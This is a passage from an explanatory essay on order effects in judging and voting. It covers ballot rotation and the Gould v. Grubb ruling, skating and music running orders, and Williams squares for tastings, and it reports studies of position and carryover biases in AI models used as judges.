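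The judges could still see the skaters and knew their names and countries. Anonymity was supposed to protect the judges from pressure by their own national federations and from anyone trying to buy a vote. If a federation asks one of nine judges to give its skater a high mark, it can check whether she did so when the results name each judge, but if they show nine unnamed marks, one of them high, it can't be sure that the high one is hers.

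The same secrecy protects a judge who is biased without any outside pressure. When marks are published with names, anyone can check whether a judge regularly gives skaters from her own country higher marks than the other judges do. Without names, a high mark might come from a compatriot or from someone who admired the performance. Anonymity therefore makes judging fairer only if outside pressure is a bigger problem than the judges' own loyalties.

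Anonymous marks can also make order effects harder to study. Researchers can still average the marks for each place in the running order, which would reveal a general advantage for late skaters. But if the organisers also shuffle the marks separately for each skater, researchers can't follow one judge from one performance to the next, so they can't test whether that judge became harsher after giving a high mark. Chen and colleagues ran this kind of test on asylum judges and umpires.

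## What do rotation and random draws fix, and for whom?

Blind judging does not change the order of the contestants, so organisers who worry about order effects have to change the order itself. A random draw is fair beforehand because every contestant has the same chance of a favourable position, but one of them still ends up with it. Rotation shows different orders to different voters or judges, so all the contestants share the favourable position and the result is more accurate.

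Suppose 50.5% of voters would choose Ann over Bob if order had no effect, and that being listed first adds one percentage point to a candidate's share. If officials toss a coin to choose one order for all the ballots, Ann gets 51.5% if she is listed first and 49.5% if Bob is. The toss treats both candidates equally, but it gives Bob an even chance of winning an election he should lose. If officials instead print each order on half the ballots, Ann gets 51.5% on one half and 49.5% on the other, and wins with 50.5%.

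Rotation cancels only the part of the first-position advantage that is the same for every candidate. If Ann gains three points from being listed first and Bob gains one, her share is three points too high on half the ballots and one point too low on the other half, so overall she ends up one point above her true share. Freeder and colleagues found that some groups of candidates do gain more from being listed first than others.

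### The Santa Monica case

Until 1975, California put incumbents first on the ballot in most statewide elections, and Santa Monica's charter did the same for its city council. Renee Gould and Richard Palmer, who were challenging the incumbents in April 1973, sued the city. They asked the court to rotate the order of names across ballots or, if that was impossible, to set it by random draw. After a four-day trial, the judge agreed that candidates at the top of the ballot had an advantage. There was no time to print rotated ballots, so he ordered a random draw. The city appealed.

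Tobriner (1975) wrote the Supreme Court of California's unanimous opinion against the city in *Gould v. Grubb*. He argued that reserving the top places for incumbents reduces the weight of every vote for a challenger. Drawing lots avoids this problem because it favours no fixed group. But he also warned that a candidate with fewer "conscious" supporters could win on the votes of people who know or care little about the contest, which would undermine majority rule. That can happen just as easily when the candidate gets the top place by lot, as Bob did.

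The city replied that most voters are mainly deciding whether to keep the incumbent, and that putting the incumbent first helps them find the name. Tobriner answered that the ballot could label the incumbent instead. A brief supporting the city argued that somebody has to come first, so it might as well be the incumbent. Tobriner rejected this too, partly because rotation can largely remove the distortion. The court also ruled out alphabetical order, which makes names easier to find but permanently favours people with early surnames. Voters can find their candidate beforehand on a sample ballot.

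The court relied heavily on a study by Scott that, as Ho and Imai explain, estimated that being listed first adds at least five percentage points. Scott used ten races and gave no margin of error, and later studies usually found an advantage of one to three points. The court may therefore have overestimated the effect, but its argument holds as long as the effect is large enough to decide some elections.

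Federal appeals courts have recently been less receptive to challenges to ballot-order rules. In *Jacobson v. Florida Secretary of State* (2020), the Eleventh Circuit ordered the dismissal of a challenge to Florida's rule listing the governor's party first, because the plaintiffs had not shown that the rule injured them. The Fourth Circuit upheld a similar West Virginia rule in *Nelson v. Warner* (2021). It weighed what it saw as a modest burden on voters against the state's interest in an orderly ballot, whereas the California court had demanded a compelling reason. But in *Mecinas v. Hobbs* (2022), the Ninth Circuit let a challenge to Arizona's rule go ahead.

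### Drawing an alphabet

California's legislature responded to the Santa Monica ruling with the alphabet lottery described earlier. The law requires officials to put each letter in an opaque capsule of uniform weight, size and texture, and to shake the container "vigorously". The public may watch the draw, which takes place after the state has certified the candidates. Ho and Imai point out that this timing prevents parties from picking candidates whose names suit the new alphabet.

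A random alphabet doesn't give every candidate the same chance of being listed first. Suppose Adams, Allen and Baker are running. Baker comes first whenever B is drawn before A, which happens half the time. Adams and Allen share the other half, so each has a one-in-four chance. Drawing lots separately for this contest would give all three candidates a one-in-three chance.

North Carolina randomly draws only a starting letter and a direction for the alphabet, forwards or backwards. Center for Civic Design's *Ballot Order* (2025), a guide for American election officials, illustrates this with five candidates called Cohen, Garcia, Li, Tawa and Williams. If the alphabet always ran forwards, Tawa would come first for eight of the 26 starting letters (M to T) and Williams for only three (U to W). Running it backwards half the time makes the chances of coming first more equal, ranging from 17% for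 Garcia and Williams to 25% for Li.

The guide nevertheless prefers one random alphabet for the whole state to a separate lot for each contest, because a single draw is easier to publish and makes the ballots easier to proofread. This seems a reasonable trade-off if the alphabet is fully random, since nobody knows in advance which letters will do well. The Center for Civic Design also recommends bingo cages and lottery machines over computer programs, partly because it says a program can't produce the same order twice. A program that starts from a published number can in fact reproduce its order exactly, but a bingo cage is much easier for a sceptical candidate to check.

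Drawing the ballot order by lot gives any candidate a chance at the advantage of being listed first, but it doesn't by itself make the result more accurate. In California's local elections, where every voter in a contest sees the same randomly drawn order, the candidate listed first still wins in about one contest in ten where they would otherwise have lost.

### How finely should officials rotate?

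In statewide contests, California also rotates the names through its 80 assembly districts, but these large districts differ in their politics, so one candidate may still be listed first in the districts where that helps most. Precincts are much smaller, so rotating by precinct spreads the first position more evenly. In the New York primary that Koppell and Steen studied, each of the four candidates for governor was listed first in about 1,400 precincts, enough for most accidental differences between precincts to average out.

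Tasmania's Robson rotation varies the order of a party's candidates from one ballot paper to another within the same electorate. Two people on the same street can get different orders, so differences between districts matter much less.

The Center for Civic Design treats rotation as an optional addition to a random alphabet. For a statewide office, its example moves the top name to the bottom in each new district, as California does. For the state assembly, it suggests starting the alphabet one letter later in each district. This varies the order between contests, but each assembly district elects its own member, so everyone voting in a contest still sees the same candidate listed first.

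Rotating letters would also be a poor way to rotate names in a statewide contest. In the Center for Civic Design's sample alphabet, W, L and G are the seventh, eighth and 24th letters. None of the five candidates above has a name that begins with any of the 15 letters between L and G, so Garcia would come first for 16 of the 26 starting letters and Li for only one. Rotating the names instead puts each candidate first in one district out of five.

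Marcinkiewicz writes in *There are costs and benefits to rotating the names of candidates* that printing several versions of a ballot now costs little, especially where people vote by computer. A more serious drawback is that some people, such as elderly voters, may struggle to find their candidate in an unfamiliar order. He still recommends rotation where voting is compulsory, because more people then vote without caring who wins. Australia, which has compulsory voting, replaced alphabetical order with random placement after 1984, and some researchers now want it to rotate names as well. Random placement did not end the order effect there, because a draw changes who benefits from the top place without making the place less valuable.

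Marcinkiewicz opposes rotation in Polish parliamentary elections. Voters choose one candidate from a party list of up to 40 names, and party leaders decide the order. A voter who likes the party but knows none of the candidates can treat a high place on the list as the leaders' recommendation. Rotation would remove that information. Whether this is a loss depends on whether the voter wants to follow the leaders and whether the leaders reward ability or loyalty.

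### Patterns on ranked ballots

Rotation works less simply when voters rank the candidates. Many American ranked ballots are grids, with a row for each candidate and a column for each rank. Someone who fills in a diagonal line from the top left ranks the candidates in the order printed, which Australians call a donkey vote. Other voters fill in zigzags. Atsusaka (2024), in *Analyzing Ballot Order Effects When Voters Rank Candidates*, calls these habits pattern ranking and distinguishes them from a preference for a particular place on the ballot.

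In online surveys, 258 people in Oakland and 354 in Alaska ranked real candidates listed in random order. There was little sign that being listed in a particular position helped a candidate. Of 264 estimates, 24 were statistically significant, compared with about 13 expected by chance, and they formed no consistent pattern. But some ways of filling in the grid were more common than others. With four candidates there are 24 ways to fill it in, and if everyone followed their own preferences, each would appear in about 4.2% of answers. The straight diagonal, which ranks the candidates in the order listed, was significantly more common than that.

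Each person also ranked the same candidates twice, in two slightly different questions. In the two Alaskan contests, 31% and 37% of people drew the same shape both times, although only 3% and 1.6% saw the candidates in the same order both times. Many of them were probably hurrying through the survey, so we may learn little about real voters from these figures.

Alaska's 2022 Senate election provides a more realistic test. The state lists the candidates alphabetically in the first of its 40 districts and rotates the order from each district to the next, so each of the four orders appeared in ten districts. Atsusaka took the voters who ranked all four candidates and compared how often they chose each order in the districts that printed it and in the other districts. The four orders were more common where they were printed, by 0.6, 0.6, 3.2 and 1.4 percentage points, which suggests that between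 0.6% and 3% of these ballots were donkey votes. These estimates are rough, since there is no obvious reason why donkey voting should be five times as common under one rotation as under another. Some of the variation probably comes from political differences between the districts.

Atsusaka warns that votes that draw a fixed shape on the ballot could affect results even if officials fully randomised the order of candidates. That risk seems small in a large electorate. If all 24 possible orders of four candidates are equally common, these votes give every candidate the same number of first choices, second choices and so on, so they favour nobody on average, even though they carry no information about voters' preferences.

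Simple rotation leaves a larger problem because it uses only four of the 24 possible orders. Suppose the first version of an Alaskan ballot lists Chesbro, Kelley, Murkowski and Tshibaka, in that order, and 400 people cast donkey votes, ranking the candidates as listed, with 100 on each version. Each candidate gets 100 of these first choices. If Kelley then has the fewest votes overall and is eliminated, all 100 of his donkey votes go to Murkowski, because she is second on the version that lists him first. With all 24 orders, those 100 votes would split about evenly, giving each remaining candidate about 33.

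### Running orders in skating and music

Contests rarely rotate the order of performers, and some that once drew lots have moved towards ordering performers by rank. Under the International Skating Union's *Special Regulations & Technical Rules* (2018), the draw for the short programme, the first round at championships, put higher-ranked skaters in the later half. For the free skate, the second round, officials sorted skaters by their results so far and drew lots only within small groups. In the men's and women's events, the top three after the short programme drew lots for the last three starting positions.

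The union then replaced most of the remaining lots with a fixed rule, under which skaters perform in the reverse order of their short-programme results. It first announced this in January 2023, in an infectious disease guideline for its events (ISU, 2023). ISU's *Changes in Special Regulations and Technical Rules* (2024) made it a general rule. The table shows how the rule affects individual skaters in a field of 24 men or women, assuming no ties.

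| Result in the short programme | Average place in the free skate, 2018 rules | Place in the free skate, 2024 rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 23rd | 24th |
| 3rd | 23rd | 22nd |
| 13th | between 9th and 10th | 12th |
| 24th | between 3rd and 4th | 1st |

If late skaters get higher marks, as Bruine de Bruin found, both rules give most of that advantage to the skaters who are already ahead. The 2024 change mattered less than the earlier decision to sort skaters by results, because it moved the leader back by only one place on average. But a skater in last place can no longer draw a better slot.

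In the ISU's *Agenda of the 59th Ordinary Congress* (2024), the union's council wrote that reverse order suits television, lets everyone know at once when each skater will perform, and is easier for spectators to follow. It did not list fairer marking as a reason. The short-programme marks may themselves contain an order effect, in which case giving the late places to the top scorers adds to it, even if those places can be defended as a reward for skating well.

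The 2018 rules for the World and European Championships also used a draw to change the judges between rounds. Nine of 13 judges marked the short programme, and the four who had not served joined five of the others for the free skate. New judges have no earlier marks to defend, which may reduce the influence of first impressions. But all nine still watched the skaters in the same order.

The Queen Elisabeth Competition still draws lots for the playing order. According to its *The competition proceedings*, musicians play in that order from the first public round on. Every musician has the same chance of a good position before the draw, but one bad draw can hurt a musician in the first round, the semifinal and the final. If the organisers drew lots again before each round, a musician who reached the final would have about a one-in-eight chance of playing in the early half every time. With a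 single draw, the chance is close to one in two.

Reversing the running order between two rounds would work even better if the rounds counted equally. In the earlier example, four skaters are equally good and each later place adds 0.1 to the mark. If they skate in the order A, B, C, D in one round and D, C, B, A in the next, A gains nothing and then 0.3, B gains 0.1 and then 0.2, and all four finish level. Skating's practice of having the leaders skate last has the opposite effect, because D leads after the first round and so skates last again.

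*Making your mind up* (George, 2023) raises a similar possibility for the Eurovision Song Contest, where the juries judge a separate performance before the live final. The organisers could reverse the running order between the two shows, so that a song the juries heard early would come late for viewers. If the two votes counted equally and order affected both to the same degree, the effects would largely cancel. Instead, producers have chosen the running order since 2013, so songs no longer have even the equal chance of each position that a random draw would give them.

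### Why a live panel can't rotate

Eurovision could vary the order because each song has two performances and two sets of voters. A jury that hears each performance once can't do this, because all its members hear the same order. To give jurors different orders, each musician would have to play once for each order. With 12 finalists and 12 orders, an orchestra would have to accompany 144 performances instead of 12. The jurors would still be judging different performances, since no musician plays a concerto identically 12 times.

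Recordings remove this obstacle. The Queen Elisabeth competition selects its first-round musicians from videos, and jurors watching separately could each start with a different one. Judges could also read written applications in different orders, or taste wines in different orders, since one bottle can serve several judges. Applicants have to answer each interviewer afresh, but separate interviewers can meet them in different orders, as they did in the German grant programme.

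### Balancing neighbours as well as places

Once every judge can have a different order, the organiser has to choose the orders. Rotating four wines (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC) puts each wine in each position once, but mostly keeps the same wines next to each other. If A is outstanding, B suffers from the comparison in three of the four orders because it comes right after A, while C and D never directly follow A.

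A Williams square, named after the statistician E. J. Williams, also balances which wine comes directly before which. For four wines, A to D, the first order can be ABDC. Each new order replaces every letter in the previous one with the next letter of the alphabet, except that D becomes A. This gives BCAD, CDBA and DACB.

The starting order, 0, 1, 3, 2, works because its steps are all different. The step from 0 to 1 is one, from 1 to 3 is two, and from 3 to 2 is three, because the count returns to 0 after 3. Adding 1 to every number keeps the steps the same but starts each of them from a new wine. Over the four orders, every wine is therefore followed once by each of the other three. Simple rotation starts from 0, 1, 2, 3, where every step is one, so the same pairs recur.

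Suppose wine A deserves a mark of 8 and the other wines deserve 6, and every taster takes one point off the wine that comes directly after A. Each of the four orders goes to the same number of tasters.

| Wine | Deserved mark | Average with simple rotation | Average with a Williams square |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 6 | 5.25 | 5.75 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 5.75 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 5.75 |

Simple rotation wrongly puts B last. The Williams square correctly leaves B, C and D tied, but it only spreads the points lost to the contrast effect equally among them, so A leads by 2.25 points instead of 2.

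Tasting panels give each person a separate tray of coded samples, served in the order set by one row of the square. With 24 tasters and four wines, six people get each order. Every wine then comes first for six people and directly follows each of the other wines for six people. The number of tasters should be a multiple of four, or some orders will appear more often than others. The judges of *The Great British Bake Off* could use a simple version by starting at opposite ends of the table. The advantage of being tasted first would then be split between the first and last dishes, but the eight or so dishes between them still wouldn't get it.

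This construction needs an even number of items. With five wines, the steps would have to be one, two, three and four places in some order, which add up to ten. Moving ten places round a circle of five leads back to the start, so the last wine would be the same as the first. The usual solution is to use ten orders instead of five, so that each wine directly follows every other wine twice.

A Williams square also balances only which item comes immediately before. In the four orders above, B and D each come two places after A once, but C never does. In the German grant interviews, the applicant two places back had about a third of the influence of the one just before, so this imbalance would usually matter less. The square wouldn't solve Alaska's problem with donkey votes either, because its only order starting with B puts C second. Using all 24 orders would balance everything, but ten items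 have 3,628,800 possible orders. With that many items, an organiser who can't use a Williams square can draw a separate random order for each judge, which balances places and neighbours on average but not exactly.

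## Do AI judges show the same order effects?

AI judges show both position effects and carryover effects, but often in a different pattern from people. Some models favour the first answer and others the second, and rearranging the prompt can reverse the preference. When a model judges many items in one prompt, it is slightly less likely to accept an item right after accepting another. Interviewers and asylum judges show the same tendency.

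### First place or second place

Researchers noticed position effects as soon as they began using language models as judges. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, and found that verdicts from OpenAI's GPT-4 broadly matched people's preferences but depended partly on the order of the answers. Wang and colleagues found that order could change which model ranked higher. Judges in this early work usually favoured the first answer. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) put the flip rates in earlier studies at 25% to 50%.

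Norman and colleagues then tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, showing each pair of answers in both orders, so an unbiased judge would give each position half the wins. The table shows how far seven of the judges were from 50%, in percentage points.

| Judge | Released | Distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 3.8 |
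| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 8.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 12.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | April 2025 | 19.2 |

GPT-5.4 picked one position about 58% of the time and the other about 42%. That is further from an even split than GPT-4o, which is almost two years older, so newer models were not always less biased. The two most biased judges were also among the most repeatable, giving nearly the same verdicts each time they saw the same pairs. Repeating a question in the same order therefore doesn't reveal this kind of bias.

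A judge can pick the first answer close to 50% of the time and still change many verdicts when the order is swapped. Suppose a judge picks whichever answer comes first on 20% of pairs, whichever comes second on another 20%, and the same answer in both orders on the rest. Its flip rate is 40%, but each position wins half the time. The distance from 50% is half the difference between the rates of the two kinds of flip, so a low figure in the table doesn't rule out a high flip rate.

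In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) asked four AI judges to compare summaries of 200 science articles from *The Guardian*. They kept every summary to about a tenth of the article's length, because the judges otherwise tended to pick the longer one. When the judges had to name a winner, reversing the order of the summaries often changed the verdict, with rates ranging from 24% for GPT-OSS-120B to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

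These flips followed a pattern, unlike those of a judge choosing at random, which would flip on 50% of pairs. When the prompt put the two summaries before the article, all four judges favoured the second summary, although GPT-OSS-120B did so only slightly. When the article came first, three of the four favoured the first summary instead. In that layout, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first, in both orders, on 52 times as many pairs as it chose whichever came second. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article.

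The exception was GPT-4o-mini, which favoured the second summary in both layouts. Yet in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, it favoured the first answer on 72% of questions. That test had only 29 questions, on subjects such as coding and ethics, so the difference could come from the task, the prompt or chance. A judge's order preference on one task is not a safe guide to its preference on another.

Order can also decide which side wins overall. In *MEDit-Bench* (Ogata, Pang and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash compared videos cut by professional editors with versions cut by another model. It picked the professionals' version 55.6% of the time when that version came first and 20.2% when it came second. Repeated runs in the same order agreed on 83% to 87% of pairs, so random variation doesn't explain the gap.

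Averaged over the two orders, this judge chose the professionals' version 37.9% of the time. Human viewers preferred it in 56.7% of their first choices, so the judge disagreed with people even after averaging cancelled out the position effect.

### Do better judges change their minds less?

More accurate judges generally have lower flip rates. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested eight judges on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs designed to mislead judges. The weakest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, changed 32.0% of its verdicts when the order was reversed, while four releases of the MiniMax model changed 11.7% to 14.7%. Across the eight judges, the correlation between accuracy and flip rate was −0.957.

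Part of this relationship is arithmetic. If only one answer in a pair is correct, a judge that picks different winners in the two orders must be wrong once. Over 100 pairs, each judged in both orders, a judge that is right 90% of the time makes 20 errors, so it can flip on at most 20 pairs. A judge that is right 60% of the time makes 80 errors and could flip on as many as 80. The maximum number of flips therefore falls as accuracy rises, even if the judge is no less sensitive to order.

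Accuracy doesn't remove the problem either. Of the four MiniMax releases, the newest, MiniMax-M2.7, had the highest rate, at 14.7%. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026), a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) changed 37% of its verdicts, while a model from the same family with half as many parameters changed 31%.

The evidence on newer and stronger models is mixed. In *MIMEO* (Kassis, 2026), four judges compared pairs of answers in both orders. The table shows how often each judge gave the same verdict both times. In the first two columns, the judges chose which answer gave better advice, and in the last two, they chose which sounded more like a particular expert.

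| Judge | Advice, engineering tasks | Advice, open questions | Sounds like the expert, engineering tasks | Sounds like the expert, open questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 54% | 75% | 58% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 | 72% | 75% | 54% | 79% |
| Grok 4.6 | 70% | 60% | 72% | 93% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32% | 35% | 42% | 71% |

These figures look worse than many of the flip rates above, but the judges could also declare a tie, and a change from a win to a tie counts as a disagreement even though the judge has not switched winners. The questions were also largely matters of taste, so many pairs may have been close. The results show that frontier models can still give unstable verdicts, but they don't show that these models are more biased than older ones.

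Order mattered less in *AgentLens* (2026), which compared two pairs of programs that write code on their own, one closely matched and one with a clear favourite. In each pair, reversing the order left the same program ahead on all five measures. These results are averages, so individual verdicts may still have changed.

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) describes a test much like the one with identical stockings. Several AI judges compared two identical plain answers in both orders and called every comparison a tie. Their verdicts differed between the orders only when one answer displayed citations and the other did not. The shoppers had to name the best pair, whereas these judges could call a tie. This suggests that forcing a choice between equals creates part of the effect, but it doesn't prove that models are less biased than people.

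### The order of the possible scores

Judging one answer at a time prevents other answers from influencing the verdict, but the order of items in the instructions still can. Many prompts list the possible scores with a description of each, and the judge picks one. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* treats this list as a multiple-choice question and rearranges it so that each score appears equally often in each position.

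With five possible scores, an unbiased judge would choose each position 20% of the time. When judging summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B had the opposite bias, choosing the first position 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. GPT-OSS-120B chose each of these positions close to 20% of the time.

If the list of scores runs from 1 to 5, a judge that favours the last position will tend to give high scores, and reversing the list will make it harsher. Some answers gain more than others, so the order of the scores can also change the ranking. Across the models tested, changing that order changed which answer came top on 15% to 41% of the questions.

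When an AI judge scores several qualities in one prompt, such as the coherence and fluency of a summary, the order of those qualities also affects the scores. Contest juries have no close equivalent, because the order of the qualities they score doesn't usually change. Ballots are more similar, since voters choose from a list and the options at the top or bottom may attract more votes.

### Choosing among job applicants

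Researchers have studied how a model's choice among job applicants is affected by the other people on the list, as well as by names and sex. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) tests whether adding an applicant who should not be hired can change who is hired. The model acts as a recruiter and must hire, for example, a nurse, giving equal weight to clinical decision-making and patient care.

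Suppose Ana is better at clinical decisions and Ben is better at patient care, so the choice between them is close. The researchers add Cara, who is a little worse than Ana at both but still better than Ben at clinical decisions. Nobody should choose Cara, and adding her gives no new information about Ana or Ben. But Ana now looks better because she is clearly better than Cara, and a recruiter may become more likely to hire Ana. Psychologists first found this decoy effect in people.

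Models also show the decoy effect. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) reports that giving a model the role of recruiter produced one, and that the applicants' gender made it stronger. Because a decoy changes the set of applicants and not just their order, this is closer to the effect of the accompanying items in a batch than to an order effect. We can't tell from either result whether a model recruiter would favour the first applicant on the list or mark an applicant down for following a strong one.

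### What one verdict does to the next

Li and Ding provide the clearest evidence of carryover. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders. Each prompt contained all 30 proposals, and the judge accepted or rejected them one by one. Each judge produced 6,000 verdicts.

Gemini 2.5 Flash produced the gap reported earlier, accepting 73.0% of proposals after a rejection and 66.6% after an acceptance. Even a fair judge would show part of this gap, for the same reason as in the diving and loan studies. A judge that always accepted the same 20 of the 30 proposals would show a gap of 3.4 percentage points.

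The observed gap was 6.4 points, with a 95% interval from 3.9 to 8.9, so even the low end is larger than a fair judge would produce. Li and Ding also fitted a statistical model that takes each proposal's quality into account. It describes the chance of acceptance as the sum of four parts:

log odds of acceptance = quality + effect of previous verdicts + first-place effect + leniency of the batch

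The odds are the chance of acceptance divided by the chance of rejection, so a 75% chance of acceptance means odds of 3 to 1. Adding a fixed amount to the logarithm of the odds multiplies the odds by a fixed number.

The first part, quality, is the judge's own opinion of the proposal, apart from any effect of its position or the verdicts before it. A proposal that the judge dislikes in every order therefore has low quality in this model, even if human experts admire it.

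Suppose a proposal has a 73% chance of acceptance when the previous proposal was rejected, or odds of 2.7 to 1. If the previous proposal was accepted instead, and this lowers the log odds by 0.3, the odds fall to 2 to 1 and the chance to 67%. The same change lowers an outstanding proposal's chance only from 97% to 96%.

All three judges were less likely to accept a proposal right after accepting another. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, only the latest verdict mattered. Claude Haiku 4.5 was less likely to accept a proposal if it had accepted any of the previous three. GPT-5.4-mini showed clear effects from the latest verdict and the one three places back. There is no obvious reason why the verdict two places back should matter less than the one three places back, so that difference may be due to chance.

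The third part is an adjustment for the first proposal in the batch, which has no verdict before it. The first proposal could be even less likely to be accepted than one that follows a rejection. The adjustment was clear for Claude Haiku 4.5 and borderline for GPT-5.4-mini.

The last part allows the judge to be stricter in some batches than in others. This variation is surprisingly large, given that every batch contained the same 30 proposals. If GPT-5.4-mini would accept a proposal half the time in an average batch, it would accept it about 75% of the time in a batch one standard deviation more lenient, and about 25% of the time in a batch one standard deviation stricter. For the other two judges, the figures are about 66% and 34%. These swings are much larger than the effect of the previous verdict.

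Li and Ding tested the fitted model on 100 new batches by predicting quantities such as the chance of acceptance after an acceptance. Of the 36 results, 34 fell within the predicted ranges. This supports the model as a description of these judges on this task. It doesn't show that the judges calculate four separate parts, and other judges may need a different version.

### How much a new batch changes

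*Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) examines how many decisions would change if the same items appeared in different batches. Five fairly small models judged 2,000 items for each of three tasks: spotting harmful comments, grading short school answers and estimating the star ratings of reviews. They judged each item alone and in random batches of 25.

One student wrote, correctly, that an organism's optimum condition lies within its range of tolerance. Qwen3-4B graded this answer as correct when it appeared alone, partly correct in two random batches, and correct in a third. The model assigned a high probability to its grade each time, so its apparent confidence did not indicate that the grade was unstable.

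When AI judges assessed harmful comments and school answers, placing items in a new random batch changed 11% to 22% of decisions. Trivial edits, such as renaming the labels on the items, also change some decisions. The rate for new batches was 6.5 to 13.3 percentage points higher than for the trivial edits that changed the most decisions.

Yet the judges agreed with human labels almost as well when scoring items in batches as when scoring them one at a time. Xie and Alanwar measured agreement by how reliably the scores ranked, for example, a harmful comment above a harmless one. On this measure, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, batching changed the result by between −0.033 and +0.010.

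Checking only a judge's overall accuracy can miss changes in its grades, because new mistakes and corrections can cancel out. Suppose a judge grades 100 answers and gets 80 right. When it grades them again in a new batch, eight correct grades become wrong and eight wrong grades become correct. It still gets 80 right, but 16 students receive a different grade.

### Order, slot and company

A new batch changes three things for each item: its place in the list (its slot), the order of the other 24 items, and which items those are. To separate these effects, Xie and Alanwar also tested smaller changes, including shuffling a batch without replacing any of its items. Subtracting the effect of this shuffle from the effect of a completely new batch leaves only the effect of which other items are in the batch.

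Moving an item to a new batch changed its underlying score, and the choice of other items in the batch accounted for 11% to 22% of that variation. (The range for changed decisions is the same by coincidence.) The rest came from the order of the other items, the item's own slot, and combinations of the two. Most of the batch effect therefore remains even if the same 25 items always appear together.

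Even when an item stayed in its slot, about 11% of decisions changed when the other items changed order. The figure was only 4.0% in the first slot, where the judge has not yet given any verdicts. This difference suggests that earlier verdicts affect later ones, but the first slot could also differ from the others in other ways.

Small changes in scores can change many decisions. Suppose a judge passes about half of all items. If a change of batch contributes 1% of the total variance in scores, it changes 4.5% of decisions, and if it contributes 10%, it changes 14.4%. Because variance is a squared measure, a 1% share corresponds to a typical shift about a tenth as large as the typical difference between items, and many items lie that close to the pass mark.

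Batching also moved some verdicts consistently in one direction. Judging an item in a random batch gave a different decision from judging it alone in 10.9% to 19.8% of cases. The majority verdict of 15 independent batches still differed from the verdict on the item alone in 8.4% to 17.8% of cases. Random variation should mostly cancel out over that many batches, so the model seems to apply a different standard to those items when it judges them in batches.

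The size of the effect depends on the model and the task. Four larger models changed 6% to 15% of decisions on the same two tasks. The five smaller models were very accurate on star ratings. On that task, a new batch changed the exact rating of 16% to 21% of reviews, but only 2.9% to 3.9% of decisions about whether a review was above the cut-off. The leading commercial models are stronger than all of these, so their rates could be lower.

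### People and models compared

The table sets the main findings about people beside the closest ones for AI judges.

| People | AI judges | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Voters tend to favour the first name on a ballot | Some favour the first answer and others the second | Similar effect, less stable direction |
| Early performers often get lower marks | The first proposal in a batch may be accepted less often | Similar pattern, probably a different cause |
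| A yes is less likely straight after a yes | The same, for all three judges tested | Same pattern, cause uncertain in both |
| Interviewers may aim for their usual number of yes votes | Leniency varies between batches of identical proposals | Opposite pattern |
| A night's break almost removes carryover between interviews | A new prompt removes it completely | Same direction, but complete in models |
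| Contest judges normally use a scale in a fixed order | Rearranging the possible scores changes the verdict | No close counterpart in contests |

The carryover gap for Gemini 2.5 Flash is about the same size as the one in the grant interviews, but the two are not strictly comparable because the Gemini gap includes the part that even a fair judge would produce.

The explanation is unsettled for models, as it is for asylum judges. Li and Ding's results could reflect either contrast or the gambler's fallacy. Their statistical model includes the previous verdict but not the quality of the previous proposal, and including quality would help to distinguish the two. Xie and Alanwar cite an experiment in which Chen and colleagues placed relevant or irrelevant documents before the same target and found contrast in models' relevance judgments. This shows that models can produce contrast, but not that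 contrast explains Li and Ding's results.

Contest judges may hold back high marks early on because they have not seen the rest of the field. An AI judge has all 30 proposals in its prompt before it gives its first verdict, so if it is harsher towards the first proposal, ignorance of the others can't be the reason. Unlike the grant evaluators, who settled their marks at the end of the weekend, it also can't go back and change a verdict.

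Expertise may reduce order effects more in models than in people. More knowledgeable wine tasters still showed order effects, and experienced interviewers showed as much carryover as others. Among models, greater accuracy has usually gone with fewer flips, although the arithmetic above explains some of this, and newer models are not always less biased, as GPT-5.4 shows.

### What causes order effects inside a model?

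Several explanations for order effects in people don't transfer easily to models. A voter may stop reading once a candidate seems good enough, but a model processes the whole prompt before it gives a verdict, though it can still give the second answer too little weight. An approaching lunch break can't affect a model's verdict. Forgetting, in the ordinary sense, doesn't explain the effect either, because the first answer is still in the prompt when the model judges the second.

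The most common explanation for position effects in models concerns attention, the process by which a model draws on other parts of a text. When most language models process a word, they can use earlier words but not later ones. A model can therefore use the first answer when processing the second, but not the reverse. Zarei and colleagues cite one study in which this restriction favoured earlier text, and another in which models made better use of the beginning and end of a long prompt than of the middle.

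Zarei and colleagues did not test whether attention caused their judges' preferences. Three of the four judges reversed their order preference when the article moved, which a general preference for earlier text wouldn't explain. Whether a summary is next to the article seems to matter more. Attention could still be responsible if a model compares the article most closely with the nearest summary, but testing this would require changing the model's attention and checking whether the preference disappeared.

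Zarei and colleagues suggest instead that models fall back on position when they find little difference in quality. This resembles the finding that ballot order matters more when voters know little about the candidates. The small effect on star ratings fits the idea, since those decisions were easier. But in the summary experiment, the pairs on which judges flipped were barely more alike than the others (average similarity 0.876 compared with 0.868). Zarei and colleagues respond that nearly all their pairs were close, so the experiment had few easy pairs for comparison.

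Shaik and colleagues trained a simple statistical tool to predict, from the model's internal activity just before its first verdict, whether reversing the order would change that verdict. Given one pair whose verdict would change and one whose verdict wouldn't, the tool rated the first as more likely to change 62% to 85% of the time, depending on the judge, compared with 50% for guessing.

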